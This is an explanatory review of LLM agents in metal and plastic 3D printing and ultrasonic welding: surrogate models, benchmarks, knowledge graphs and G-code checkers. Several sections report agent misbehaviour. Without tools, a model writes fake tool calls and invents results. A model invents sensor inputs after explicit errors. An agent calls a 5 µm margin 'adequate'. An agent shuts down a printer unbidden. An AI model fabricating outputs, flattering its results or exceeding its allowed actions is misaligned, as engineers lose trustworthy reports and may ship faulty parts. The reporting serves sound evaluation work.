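A fluid simulation can predict the spatter, but each simulated track takes hours. The researchers therefore used surrogate models, which are fast formulas fitted to the results of slow simulations. The data came from 279 simulated tracks, each covering 600 microseconds of a single laser pass, at powers from 160 to 430 watts and speeds from 100 to 1,500 mm/s. The formula for the depth *D* of the melt pool is a fourth-order polynomial:

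*D*(*P*, *V*) = Σ *a*ᵢⱼ *P*ⁱ *V*ʲ, for all *i* + *j* ≤ 4

The fitting procedure chooses the 15 coefficients *a*ᵢⱼ to match the simulated depths while keeping the coefficients small. Similar formulas give the pool's width *W* and length *L*, and another polynomial gives the volume of spatter. On test data, the formulas for the pool's shape explain more than 95% of the variation between tracks, and the spatter formula explains 83%.

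Polynomials like these work well between the simulated points, but outside the simulated range their highest-power terms dominate and the predictions can become absurd. AgentAM's server therefore never uses them outside that range. If an engineer asks about 500 watts, the server calculates the result for 430 watts and attaches a flag, and the agent has instructions to report the power the server used. The server returns an error for any other alloy, or if a formula fails to load. These checks are ordinary code, so they apply to every tool call regardless of what the language model writes.

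### From the shape of the melt pool to a defect

The server also predicts which defect, if any, a setting is likely to cause. Besides keyholing and lack of fusion, it checks for balling, in which a long, narrow pool breaks into beads, much as a thin stream of water breaks into drops. It applies three tests in order and stops at the first one the pool meets.

| Test | Result | Example from the agent's answers |
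|---|---|---|
| *D*/*W* above 1.25 | Keyholing | 400 W, 300 mm/s: ratio 1.76 |
| *D* below 137 µm | Lack of fusion | 300 W, 1,200 mm/s: depth 92 µm |
| *L*/*W* between 2.35 and 3.7 | Balling | 300 W, 800 mm/s: ratio 2.76 |
| None of these | Sound | 320 W, 630 mm/s: depth 215 µm, ratios 1.06 and 2.05 |

The 137-micrometre (µm) limit is the thickness of the powder layer in the experiment that the simulations reproduce. A shallower melt pool does not reach the metal underneath, so a shop that prints thinner layers would need a different limit.

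The formulas put 94.3% of the 279 tracks in the same category as the simulation. When the researchers refitted the shape formulas to four-fifths of the tracks and tested them on the rest, agreement was still 93.4%. Both figures measure agreement between two calculations, and the same limits were applied to both to assign the labels. The study included no printed tracks, so it can't show whether settings labelled "sound" produce sound metal.

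The keyholing limit is the most uncertain. Published values for the ratio at which keyholes leave pores range from 1.0 to 2.2, and the 1.25 used here comes from tests on a nickel alloy. Raising the limit from 1.0 to 1.5 expands the sound region from 6% to 29% of the map. A shop would need to print and inspect test tracks on its own machine before relying on the map.

### Why the setting with the least spatter is close to a defect

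Reducing the laser's energy tends to reduce spatter, but it also makes the melt pool shallower. In a scan at 600 mm/s, spatter was lowest at 200 watts, where the pool was too shallow to fuse the layers. The optimizer favors lower energy to reduce spatter but rejects settings that make the pool too shallow, so it often returns one that only just meets the depth limit.

With no other constraints, the optimizer chose 160 watts, the lowest power in the simulated range, and 349 mm/s. The predicted melt pool at that setting is only 6.7 µm deeper than the powder layer. In 12 of 17 test searches, the pool depth at the chosen setting was within 10 µm of the depth limit.

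AgentAM has another search tool that keeps a margin from every limit. By default, it requires a pool at least 15 µm deeper than the powder layer, a depth-to-width ratio at least 0.10 below the keyholing limit, and a length-to-width ratio at least 0.15 outside the balling band. Power and speed must also stay at least 5% of the simulated range's width from its edges. For the same request, this tool chose 184 watts and 411 mm/s. The depth margin grew to 15.3 µm, but the predicted spatter rose by 39.8%.

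To estimate the benefit of the margins, the researchers assumed that power and speed drift with a standard deviation of 2%. They varied each recommended setting at random 1,000 times and counted how often it stayed in the sound region. Over the 17 searches, the median chance of staying in the region was 0.94 without margins and 1.00 with them. When they also added errors in the predicted shape of the pool, drawn from the formulas' errors on tracks left out of the fit, the chance fell to 0.72 without margins and 0.91 with them.

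Those errors are large compared with the margins. The depth error has a standard deviation of 8.5%, or about 12 µm for a pool of this size. That is almost twice the 6.7 µm that the plain search left, and most of the 15.3 µm that the margin provides. The error also doesn't average out during a build. If the real pool at 184 watts is shallower than the formula predicts, it will be too shallow along track after track.

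A larger depth margin can make a setting less safe. When the researchers required more than 30 µm of extra depth, the search jumped to 304 watts and 536 mm/s, near the keyholing limit. Under an assumed 5% shape error, the estimated chance of staying sound fell from 0.96 with the default margins to between 0.90 and 0.92. The depth-to-width ratio at this setting is about 1.13, so a keyholing limit of 1.0 would rule it out.

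The agent sometimes makes a small margin sound safe. In one published session, it called a depth of 142 µm "adequate", though this was only 5 µm above the limit. In another, it recommended a setting at the lower edge of the power range and said this gave "margin against process drift". The depths and powers came from the tools, but the agent added the reassuring descriptions itself. It is more reliable when engineers explicitly ask for margins. In 40 runs with prompts requesting robust or drift-tolerant settings, it used the margin tool 39 times, and all 35 settings it recommended met the stated margins.

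Using AgentAM with another alloy would require new simulations, but possibly fewer than 279. In the study, 40 to 50 well-spread simulations were enough to reproduce the map of defects. Another strategy, always choosing the setting with the lowest predicted spatter for the next simulation, found a good setting quickly, after a median of 30 simulations, but produced the least accurate map of where defects begin. An agent that only looks for the best setting would therefore be poor at judging how close that setting is to causing a defect.

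### How well the agent used its tools

The main benchmark has 145 prompts, and the researchers ran each one five times. Some prompts give the power and speed directly, while others require arithmetic, unit conversion or a guess at what casual wording means. Still others ask for the best setting under several constraints, or for something the formulas can't provide.

The agent passed the intended power and speed to the tool in 320 of 325 runs (98.5%). In one failure, it read "350 - 100 watts" as a range instead of a subtraction. In three others, it turned "a bit over a meter a second" into exactly one metre per second. It reported the spatter value correctly in all 385 runs where the researchers could score this. All 65 settings it recommended for achievable requests met the stated constraints.

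The agent did worse when it lacked a relevant fact. In 50 runs with an out-of-range power or speed, it always disclosed that the server had changed the value, but in eight of them it also gave a false range for the formulas, such as 160 to 240 watts. The tool had returned the changed value without the full range, and the agent supplied its own. After the researchers added the range to the tool's output, all 50 new answers gave it correctly.

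Another prompt asked for a prediction on an EOS M290, a model of printer. The formulas don't take the machine into account, but the agent didn't mention this in any of its five answers. When asked "is 0.5 J/mm safe?", the agent answered yes without explaining what it meant by safe. It stated its assumption or asked a question in only 68% of the 40 runs with ambiguous prompts like this one.

These last scores are approximate because two other instances of Claude did the grading. They passed two of the eight answers that contained a false range, which a simple text search caught.

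### What happens when the tools are missing

The researchers repeated the 725 runs of the benchmark with the same model and instructions but no tools, as might happen if the connection to the server failed unnoticed. The model never stated that it had no access to the tools. In 80% of runs, it wrote a fake tool call as ordinary text. It usually stopped there, but in 17.5% of all runs it also made up a result, such as a "spatter index" with a confidence interval.

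The instructions probably encouraged this, because they required the model to use its tools for every quantitative answer. With a neutral prompt, the model still gave numbers, verdicts or recommendations in 90% of the runs that called for predictions or settings, and it never mentioned that it had no predictive model to consult. When the prompt included instructions to say so and not to invent outputs, the model disclosed the lack of a predictive model in 80% of the runs but usually gave estimates anyway.

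AgentAM's defence is an answer guard, a program in the chat software that checks the agent's reply if no tool has returned a usable result. The first version blocks replies that contain tool-call code and those that give a spatter volume or melt-pool dimension in the formulas' units. In a test on saved answers, it blocked all 612 answers with fake tool calls and none of the 29 legitimate answers that needed no tool. It missed most invented facts without units, including false ranges.

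The guard was much weaker against answers to the neutral prompt, which contained no tool-call code, and caught 14% of those that failed to disclose the missing model. An expanded version, which also blocks recommended settings and a wider set of predicted values, caught 62%. When the prompt had told the language model to disclose the problem, the expanded guard caught only 11% of the answers that still did not. Most of these answers gave a verdict in words, such as whether a setting would work. A rule against verdicts would also have blocked 17 of the 29 legitimate answers.

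The guard also does nothing once a tool has returned a result, so it would not stop an agent from calling a 5 µm margin adequate.

A tool can also fail while the connection still works. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this, mainly using Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 688 requests for values from fictional company systems whose tools all returned something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it presented an unsupported value or gave a false reason for declining. None of the answers were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when it reported success with the value blanked out. This supports AgentAM's rule that the server must return an explicit error when a formula fails.

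Sethi and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt requiring the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87% over all the types of failure.

### Six questions about a batch of welds

In *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026), Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues at the University of Michigan and General Motors studied agents that answer questions about ultrasonic metal welding. In this process, a vibrating tool rubs two clamped pieces of metal together about 20,000 times a second until they bond without melting. Battery manufacturers use it to join the metal tabs in lithium-ion packs.

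The welding tool wears over time, and dirt on the metal can weaken the joint. Both are hard to see on a factory floor, so the researchers' existing software estimates them using four sensors. One classifier labels the tool new, worn or damaged, and another labels the surface clean, polished or contaminated. The agents could read the results for recorded welds from a controlled experiment but could not change the welding process. They had to answer six questions, five of them about the same batch of eight welds.

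| Question | Correct answers out of 18 |
|---|---|
| How many welds have a tool-condition label with confidence below 0.99? | 18 |
| Which sensor differs most between two given welds? | 17 |
| Which weld has the largest displacement signal? | 15 |
| Which is the first weld in the list whose tool is not new? | 14 |
| Which weld has the highest probability of a worn tool? | 13 |
| Which weld has the most confident surface label? | 13 |

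In July 2026, the researchers asked six models each question three times. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each gave 18 correct answers out of 18, and OpenAI's o4-mini gave 17. GPT-4.1-mini got 12 right and GPT-4.1 only 7, or 39%. A short program can answer all of these questions without error. The agent's advantage is that a technician can ask a new question without writing a program for it.

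Opus 4.7 did less well when the researchers reworded the question about the most worn tool, and got 9 of 27 attempts wrong. These errors would matter little to a technician, because the classifier was almost certain that five of the eight welds had a worn tool, and the difference that misled Opus was about three billionths. GPT-4.1's mistakes were more serious, because it could name a weld with a new tool as the first weld without one.

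### Where the errors came from

The researchers then repeated the tests while recording every value the tools returned. They audited 72 attempts at the four questions with the most failures, and 15 of those attempts had failed. The tools had returned correct values in every case, so all 15 were orchestration errors. In 10 failures, the agent never looked up a weld that decided the answer. In 4, it had the deciding value but still named the wrong weld, and in 1 it made up inputs for a tool. The two GPT-4.1 models accounted for 13 of the 15 failures.

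The software requires an agent to load a weld before reading its results, and each new load replaces the previous one. In nine failures, the agent loaded all eight welds before reading anything, so every later reading described only the eighth. It then named the first weld in the list. GPT-4.1 did this in all three audited attempts to find the first weld whose tool was not new, after using only 9 of the 60 tool calls it was allowed.

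The errors were largely due to the interface. When the researchers stopped GPT-4.1 from sending several tool calls at once in October 2026, its score rose from 25 to 60 correct answers out of 60. AgentAM's tools avoid the problem differently because every call specifies the power and speed it applies to, and the server runs the search.

In the failure with made-up inputs, o4-mini supplied invented sensor readings in seven of its eight calls to a summary tool that takes no inputs. The software rejected all seven calls with an explicit error, but the model still named a weld. So explicit errors, which prevented fabrication by Gemini 2.5 Flash in the test by Sethi and colleagues, don't prevent it in every model.

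### Why the errors look plausible

A wrong answer in the welding test is usually a real weld number from the list, in the requested format, so a technician who reads "12798" has no reason to suspect that the agent classified only one of the eight welds. The agent may also have received correct values from its tools, in which case rechecking the classifier would not reveal the error.

Even exact grading can miss this kind of error. The correct number of low-confidence welds is zero, so an agent that checked only one of the eight welds would probably still get full marks. The first weld in the list is also the correct answer to the question about surface confidence, so an agent that named it by default would be right by luck.

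AgentAM's published sessions contain a similar mistake. In the scan at 600 mm/s, the agent named 330 watts as the sound setting with the least spatter, at 69,297 cubic micrometres. Its own table also marks 228 watts as sound, with less spatter, at 67,561 cubic micrometres. The paper repeats the claim about 330 watts. The transcript does not show whether the tool or the agent made the mistake, and the benchmark did not score the values reported from scans. The error is harmless here because 228 watts is right beside the lack-of-fusion limit, so 330 watts is the safer choice.

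Wrong inputs are just as hard to spot. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) secretly replaced one input to an agent's first tool call with a valid but wrong value, such as another city's name. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, but three language models that judged the answers against short task descriptions detected an increase of only 2.5 percentage points. The tests used older models and simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools.

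People with the same limited information made similar mistakes. Three annotators checked 100 of Gurram's records against the task descriptions. In eight cases, the majority accepted an answer even though the agent had not run any tool. The annotators agreed closely, so a second reviewer with the same information would probably not have helped.

Reviewers may also accept an answer because disagreeing takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected mistakes less often when doing so took extra work. In the welding test, checking an answer properly would mean looking up eight welds, which is the work the technician wanted to avoid.

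Ajenifujah and colleagues recommend that factories log every tool call and the value it returned, so that people can replay doubtful decisions. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani suggest displaying the tool call beside the answer, which would make it easy to notice that the agent used 1,000 mm/s when the engineer meant slightly more. This helps less with missing calls, because the reader has to notice that something is absent. For the welding questions, a simple validator, which the study did not test, could check that the agent has a reading for every weld in the batch before releasing its answer.

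### When the tool itself is wrong

The welding scores all measure whether the agent reported the classifiers' results correctly, not whether those results were true. The tool classifier was 92.2% accurate on surface conditions it had not seen in training. The surface classifier was only 56.8% accurate on unfamiliar tool conditions, compared with about a third for guessing among its three labels.

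An agent can therefore score 100% on the question about surface confidence while passing on a label that has a large chance of being wrong. In production, contamination can weaken a joint, and a technician relying on the label might send bad welds onwards or stop the line unnecessarily. The factory would need a better classifier or strength tests on some of the welds, because better handling of the tools would not make the label more accurate.

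### A graph that limits the equations

AgentAM also depends on the quality of its formulas, and it handles their limits by refusing to go beyond the simulated range. Another option is to use a knowledge graph containing the known physics of a process to restrict the kind of formula that software fits, which can make predictions slightly outside the data less risky.

In *Mathematical Knowledge Graph-Driven Framework for Equation-Based Predictive and Reliable Additive Manufacturing* (January 2026), Cha and Kim built a knowledge graph for printers that harden liquid resin with light. This graph stores equations, whereas ARKNESS retrieves stored values such as cutting speeds. GPT-4o mini extracted the graph's contents from 20 papers. The graph has 994 nodes, 48 of them equations. Its ontology links each equation to its input and output variables, its assumptions and the range in which it holds.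 Software removes any equation that lacks an input or an output.

To make a prediction, software finds the part of the graph related to the request and gives it to a language model. The model proposes several equations for the desired quantity. It may use only the variables in that part of the graph, plus unknown constants such as *k*₁ and *k*₂. Ordinary software then rejects equations it can't parse and calculates the values of the constants that best fit the measurements.

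Cha and Kim tested this on measurements of how deeply resin hardens under different amounts of light. The usual formula is the Jacobs working curve:

*C* = *D*ₚ ln(*E* / *E*ₒ)

Here *C* is the hardened depth, *E* is the light energy per unit area, and *D*ₚ and *E*ₒ are constants for the resin. The researchers fitted equations to data up to 250 millijoules per square centimetre and extended them to 300. The equations the model proposed without the graph fitted the data but became unstable above 250. With the graph, the model proposed the Jacobs curve and two others, *k*₁*E*/(*k*₂ + *E*) and *k*₁ exp(−*k*₂/*E*), and all three gave plausible depths at 300.

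This test used only one set of measurements and one point outside the fitted range. The three equations give similar predictions at 300, but they would differ widely at much higher energies, because the Jacobs curve keeps rising with energy while the other two level off at *k*₁. The graph contains no basis for choosing among them.

The graph also made the task easy, because the part given to the model already contained the Jacobs equation. An engineer who knows resin printing would have started from the same formula. Cha and Kim compared the graph only with no guidance, so it is unclear whether plain text would have worked as well. Naghavi Khanghah, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Extrapolative Modeling of Manufacturing Processes*, had already used passages from papers in a similar way, without a graph. They fitted equations for three processes, using 30 measurements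 for each, and the equations often extrapolated better than conventional machine learning.

Cha and Kim also calculate a confidence score for each prediction. The score is a weighted sum of four parts: distance from the data (40%), quality and stability of the fit (30%), agreement with the graph's physics (20%), and uncertainty of the prediction (10%). The physics score was the same for all three equations, so it did not help to choose between them. The confidence score is meant only for comparing predictions and does not give the probability that one is correct.

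The graph can store the range in which each equation is valid, but the confidence score's factor for that range is currently fixed at 1, so the score does not drop when a prediction falls outside the range. An engineer would have to check the range by hand, whereas AgentAM's server enforces its own range on every call.

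## AutoMEX: from a written request to a printed plastic part

The agents in the laser and welding studies could only advise. *AutoMEX* (Fan, 2025) describes a system that also operates the machine. A user writes a request, and LLM agents generate a CAD model, recommend printing settings, slice the model and run a material extrusion printer "with minimal human intervention". A knowledge graph drawn from the scientific literature supplies advice on materials, settings and design.

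The abstract does not define "minimal", so it is unclear how much authority the agents have. They only propose for approval if a person checks the program and presses start, but they have execution authority if they start the printer themselves with no validator in between.

### What an error would do at each link

An error in the CAD model is hard to notice when the shape looks right. *LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 30 AI systems on building 200 objects, such as furniture and laboratory instruments, mostly from a name and a picture. GPT-6 Astra scored 96 out of 100 for avoiding parts that collide and 87 for stability, but only 45 for including all the parts the object needs to function and 19 for whether the object worked in simulation. Claude Fable 5.1 did about equally well, and no system scored above 23 on the simulation measure.

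These objects have several parts and often joints, so a one-piece bracket should be easier. But a person who glanced at a picture of the design would probably approve many that don't work. Stating the required functions in the request helps more than telling the agent to try again. It raised the score for working in simulation by an average of 12 points, while giving the models up to three rounds to revise their work improved results by only about 2%.

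*RocketSmith* (Pak, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain for rockets about a metre long, but without a knowledge graph. Its agent runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and writes a short program for each part. Ordinary software can then check the dimensions of the resulting solid against the design. People reviewed the models on screen, printed the parts, adjusted them to fit and assembled them. A safety officer inspected every rocket before launch.

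On 3 May 2026, all four rockets flew stably, but only two came back fit to fly again. In one of the other two, the charge that releases the parachute split the printed body. In the other, the sections failed to separate, and the rocket hit the ground at high speed. Measuring or looking at a part doesn't show how it will behave under load, so these faults appeared only in flight.

Some errors in the printing settings are harder to notice than others. An operator would soon notice a part that warps or comes off the platform, but weak bonds between layers could go unnoticed until somebody put a load on the part.

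Slicing software then cuts the model into layers and writes G-code, the program that controls the printer's movements, temperatures and flow of plastic. Holes or duplicate surfaces in the model can cause errors at this stage, and different slicers can produce different programs from the same model. *Formalizing Linear Motion G-code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing* (2025) notes that users may need several repair tools, or another slicer, before a print succeeds. Its software checks G-code against fixed rules, compares the output of different tools and shows deviations on a heatmap before printing. Without such a check, a person would have to spot deviations in the slicer's preview.

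Operating the printer depends on facts that may not be in any file. A program written for one plastic will usually run with another on the spool, and many printers will start with an earlier part still on the platform. Karuka and Nguyen (2026), in *In-process large language model requesting through knowledge graphs*, simulated collisions with a leftover part, a scraper and a camera. Their simulation classified all 11 test cases correctly, but it contained the position of every obstacle. On a real printer, a person or a camera has to find the obstacles.

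### What the two AutoMEX results measure

Fan reports a query acceptance rate of 94.6% for the recommendation system. The abstract doesn't give the number of queries or define acceptance, which could mean that experts approved the answer or only that the system returned a usable one. Either way, the rate covers only the recommendations, and an accepted recommendation can still lead to a failed print.

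A chain of steps is also less reliable than any single step. If each of AutoMEX's four steps worked 94.6% of the time and failed independently, all four would succeed for about 80% of requests (0.946⁴). This is only an illustration, because Fan's abstract gives no success rate for generating models, slicing or operating the printer.

The other result is that parts printed with the recommended settings were up to 9.6% stronger. This is better evidence in one respect, because it concerns the parts themselves. However, 9.6% is the best case, and the typical gain could be much smaller. The gain also depends on the settings used for comparison. A printer's default settings usually balance strength against speed and appearance, so settings chosen for strength may beat them by using more plastic or more time. The figure also does not show how much the graph contributed, because a language model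 without it might have recommended similar settings.

Fan concludes that AutoMEX is suitable for batch production. That conclusion needs a test of how many parts in a row the system can print correctly without help, and neither figure measures this.

### How experts and a model built a graph of materials

Du, Zheng and Zhang (2026) show in more detail how a graph can support such recommendations. Their August 2026 paper, *Task-Driven 3D Printability Assistance via Geometry- and Knowledge-Grounded LLM Reasoning*, describes a printability assistant from the Colorado School of Mines. It is for people who have a 3D model and know what the part is for, but don't know which plastic or settings to use. The assistant produces a report, and a person does the printing.

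AutoMEX's knowledge graph has 52 nodes: 25 materials, 12 material properties, 8 applications and 7 constraints on the printer or process. It has 347 typed links, or edges, between them: 72 connect applications to materials, 96 connect properties to materials, and 179 record which materials are feasible on which printers. Experts defined the structure, and a language model helped fill it in from manufacturers' documents.

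| Part of the graph | What experts fixed | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology | The types of node and link | Nothing |
| Materials | Which materials to include and their names | Match synonyms |
| Applications and properties | The structure of these nodes | Extract and group descriptions |
| Links | What each type of link means | Suggest missing links |
| Weights on the links | The scoring terms and how to scale them | Suggest starting values |

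The experts checked every node, link and weight the model suggested. That is feasible for 347 links but would be slow for the thousands of triples in ARKNESS.

When a user describes a task, the software activates the relevant applications and properties and removes materials the printer can't use. It then scores each remaining material *m*:

*s*(*m*) = Σ αₐ*w*ₐₘ + Σ αₚ*w*ₚₘ − *d*(*m*) − *f*(*m*)

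The first sum covers the activated applications, and the second covers the activated properties. Each α measures how strongly the task activates a node, and each *w* is the weight of the link from that node to the material. The penalty *d* reflects how hard the material is to print, for example because it warps or needs drying, and *f* reflects how poorly the material suits the printer.

Suppose a user wants a part that can stay in a hot car. This request activates "heat resistance" with a strength of 1. With weights invented for this example, polycarbonate might score 0.9 for heat resistance minus 0.3 for printing difficulty, or 0.6. PLA, a common plastic that prints easily but softens in heat, might score 0.2 minus 0.05, or 0.15. The software passes the ranking and the links that produced it to the language model, so an engineer can trace why polycarbonate came first. AutoMEX's actual weights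 are rules of thumb that experts approved.

Choosing a plastic doesn't determine which way up to print the part. A separate program therefore scores six orientations:

*S* = 0.58*U* + 0.16 min(1, *L*/10) + 0.12(1 − min(1, *B*)) + 0.14*H*

Here *U* is the share of the surface that may need support from below, *L* is the height divided by the shorter horizontal side, *B* is the share of the footprint that touches the platform, and *H* is the height divided by the part's largest dimension. The program selects the option with the lowest score. It also warns about problems such as holes in the 3D model, and the language model combines this evidence with the material ranking in its report.

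### Testing the recommendations on printed parts

Du and colleagues tested the assistant on one printer, a Bambu Lab X1 Carbon, with four plastics. They wrote two tasks for each of four shapes. For example, one task called for a bridge-shaped part that only had to look clean underneath, and the other called for the same shape as a car dashboard part that had to carry 300 grams at 85°C for half an hour with almost no lasting bend. They ran each of the eight tasks three times with each of four methods, for 96 trials. The language model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025.

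| Method | Printed successfully, out of 24 | Also passed the task's test |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry rules only | 12 | 8 |
| Language model only | 9 | 5 |
| Language model and graph | 0 | 0 |
| Language model, graph and geometry rules | 18 | 16 |

The zero is the most useful result for judging systems like AutoMEX because it shows that a knowledge graph about materials can improve one part of an answer while making the whole answer useless. The graph made the model better at choosing materials, but the model often left out the orientation or supports, and the researchers counted incomplete recommendations as failures. Without the graph, the model gave generic advice, which was sometimes complete.

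The full system printed a part in 18 of its 24 trials (75%), and in 16 trials (two-thirds) the part passed the task's test. With so few trials, the researchers' method for estimating statistical uncertainty gives a range of roughly 55% to 88% for the printing rate. That range is probably too narrow, because the system printed the part every time in six of the eight cases and failed every time in the other two, so the repeats added little information about how it would do on new parts.

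In a larger set of 40 material choices, the full system picked the reference plastic 90% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the language model alone. It mostly erred by confusing PLA with PETG, another rigid plastic. The researchers allowed only one correct plastic for each task, so some of these errors may have been reasonable alternatives.

When a print fails, the user can tell the assistant what went wrong, and it stores the report and uses it to generate a new recommendation. After this step, all six trials that had failed produced parts that passed their task tests. But the system already had the results of those six cases, so the retries don't show that it improved on new ones.

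A language model may also use the feedback to change the graph's links, material scores and difficulty penalties. Experts checked the original graph, but Du and colleagues don't describe any expert check of these changes. A user with damp filament could report that a good material prints badly, and the next user might then get a worse recommendation.

### Graphs that change during production

Fan names the need for continual updates as a remaining problem for AutoMEX. *3DprintMIND* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by connecting the knowledge graph to a production line. A language model combines production data and manufacturing knowledge in a graph that changes over time. A neural network called a temporal graph network then learns a list of numbers for each node, based on its links and when they appeared, and the system uses these lists to find relevant facts. An agent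 analyses anomalies and supports decisions. The researchers tested the system on a laboratory 3D printing line, where the temporal graph network clearly outperformed the alternatives they tested.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) automated these updates in an earlier graph for a 3D printing line, described in *Meta-knowledge triple driven multi-modal knowledge graph construction method*. Production events triggered new entries, which the researchers call "self-growth". Anomaly-detection software also wrote its results into the graph, where they could help control the line.

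Automatic updates solve the problem of stale entries, but it is unclear who checks the new ones. A temperature reading needs little review if the sensor works. An entry such as "part 31 warped" depends on a detector that may be wrong, and "part 31 warped because the platform was too cold" adds a guess about the cause. All three entries could satisfy the ontology and still be false. If the agent later retrieves a false cause and recommends a hotter platform, the graph will appear to support its advice. The abstracts of both systems describe automatic updates but do not mention anyone approving them.

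In Karuka and Nguyen's tests, language models were more reliable at reporting a print's current status than at judging whether it had succeeded. They connected a graph to a Prusa i3 MK3S+ printer and stored the printer's current state along with 60-second summaries of its movement and temperatures. They then made 50 prints and questioned two OpenAI models, which they call GPT-4-mini and GPT-5-mini. With the graph, both models reported the current status correctly every time. When asked whether a print had succeeded or failed, GPT-5-mini was right 81% of the time with the graph, and an ordinary search of the summaries did slightly better, at 85%. GPT-5-mini's definite answers using the graph were wrong 14% of the time.

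A system that saved those answers as facts would add a false entry for about one in seven definite verdicts. A factory could add sensor readings to the graph automatically but hold a model's conclusions until a person approves them. It would also need to record the source of every entry, so that an engineer who finds a faulty detector can remove everything it added.

### Checking the program before the print

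*LLM-ADAM*, published in May 2026, checks the G-code between slicing and printing, a point where AutoMEX's abstract mentions no check. It has no knowledge graph. One language model reads the G-code and lists its settings, such as nozzle temperature and fan speed. Another reads the manuals for the printer and plastic and lists the recommended ranges. Ordinary code then compares the two lists and calculates how far each setting falls outside its range, as a fraction of the range's width. For example, if the manual recommends 200 to 220°C and the G-code sets 230°C, the setting is 10 degrees above a 20-degree range, so the deviation is 0.5.

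A third model receives this table, both lists and a shortened copy of the G-code. It labels the file as good or as likely to cause one of four defects: too little plastic, too much plastic, warping or stringing (stray threads). The arithmetic is therefore reliable if the lists are right, but a language model still makes the final decision. In a test on 20 files, even the best model for reading G-code, GPT-5.4-mini, got about one of the 18 values in each file's list wrong (94.4% were correct).

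The main test used 200 files for two desktop printers and two plastics, 160 designed to produce a defect and 40 to produce a good part. The researchers printed every file and inspected the parts by eye. With Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the manuals and making the final decision, the system labelled 87.5% of the files correctly. The same model working alone from the shortened G-code labelled 59.5% correctly, even with a carefully written prompt.

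The system caught almost all the defective files, and most of its errors were false alarms. In a preliminary test with eight good files, the best versions recognized only four as good, and one version recognized none. This weakness is less visible in the main test because four-fifths of its files were defective. A program that rejected every file would have been right 80% of the time, though it could not have named the defects.

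Ordinary printing has a different mix of good and bad files. Fabbaloo's *LLM Agents Step Into The 3D Printer Control Loop* (2026) cites an estimate from Carnegie Mellon researchers that 20% of PLA prints fail. If 20 of every 100 files were bad, and the checker caught them all but also flagged half of the good ones, 40 of its 60 warnings would be false. The share of false warnings could be higher, because many prints fail for reasons that aren't in the file, such as a dirty platform. But some of the good test files had deliberately unusual settings, so ordinary good files may cause fewer false alarms.

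*LLM-ADAM* also reads only part of the program. To keep the text short, it retains the settings, the start-up commands, the first three layers and the last layer. For a 20 mm tall part with 0.2 mm layers, that is 4 layers out of 100. It would miss a temperature change halfway up and could miss a malicious edit, one of the threats the paper aims to catch. It doesn't compare the shape with the user's request, and it can't tell which plastic is on the spool or whether the platform is clear. Somebody has to supply the right manuals, and when the system finds a problem, an operator has to correct the settings.

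The system could still replace part of a person's check. Few people would read thousands of lines of G-code and compare each setting with a manual, and the system rarely missed the four defects it was built to find. A workshop could reasonably let it approve the settings in ordinary files and have a person review the ones it flags. But if most warnings are false, the reviewer may start to dismiss them without looking closely.

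The deviation table shouldn't be the only approval before an agent starts a printer. A person, or other software that reads every layer, still has to compare the toolpath with the intended part, and someone has to look at the machine. A workshop could also make the table a true validator by having ordinary code block any program whose temperatures exceed the printer's limits, however the language model labels the program.

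## Changing printer settings during a build and between builds

Checking the G-code can't catch faults that appear during printing. A research group at Carnegie Mellon University has built two systems that give an agent access to a real printer. LLM-3D Print changes the settings of a plastic printer during a build. A later system for laser sintering chooses the settings for the next build, and a person sees them before starting the machine. Both systems ran in a laboratory, and neither has a knowledge graph.

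### One correction in LLM-3D Print

In *LLM-3D Print*, Jadhav, Pak and Barati Farimani (2024) connected GPT-4o to a Creality Ender 5 Plus, a consumer material extrusion printer. They installed Klipper, open-source firmware that moves much of the control work to an ordinary computer. Other programs can use this computer to read the printer's state and send G-code to the printer during a print. Two cameras show the part from above and from the front.

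The main test part was a wrench printed in PLA. From the second layer on, the researchers reduced the flow of plastic by 25% and set the speed to 170 mm/s, so the agent had something to correct. Before layer 9, they disturbed the nozzle's vertical movement by hand. If they had used a command, the agent could have found the cause in the printer's records.

The correction after layer 9 went through these steps:

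1. The printer paused and parked its nozzle, and the cameras photographed the part.
2. An image agent compared the photographs with those of the previous layer. It reported uneven extrusion, stringing and separation between layers.
3. A planning agent listed the facts needed to find the cause. Another agent read them from the printer, including the flow rate, fan speed, nozzle height and retraction settings. Retraction pulls the filament back before the nozzle travels, so that it drips less.
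4. A second planning agent chose the changes. Earlier corrections had only partly worked, so it went further and raised the flow from 105% to 110% and the retraction speed from 50 to 55 mm/s. It also lengthened the retraction and adjusted the nozzle height.
5. An executor agent sent the changes as G-code and read the printer's replies. When a command fails, this agent tries another.
6. A final agent resumed the print.

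A supervisor agent decides which of the other agents runs next, and no person approves the changes to the printer settings. The whole process takes 15 to 45 seconds per layer, which would add 25 to 75 minutes to a part with 100 layers.

An expert who marked up the photograph of layer 9 found the same three defects as the model, plus a blob of plastic that it had missed. The blob ended in fine strands, so it looked much like stringing.

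The inspection itself caused some of the stringing, because the nozzle had to stop and move away after every layer. The agent's changes to the retraction settings reduced it but didn't eliminate it. The researchers had expected some dripping and printed a small cylinder beside the wrench to collect the plastic that oozed during each pause.

### What the agent could change

In early tests, the researchers gave GPT-4o the full documentation for the printer's firmware, which was more text than it could take in at once. The agent occasionally shut the printer down, typically because it mistook persistent errors for a critical failure. The researchers then gave it a shorter list of commands that left out shutdown, restart and permanent changes to the firmware. The agent could still change the speed, acceleration, fan, bed temperature and many other settings, but a person or the firmware has to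 shut the printer down in a real emergency.

Leaving a command off a list is weaker than blocking it, and Jadhav and colleagues describe no program that would reject a shutdown command if the agent sent one. The executor's instructions also encourage it to keep searching with synonyms when it can't find the command it needs.

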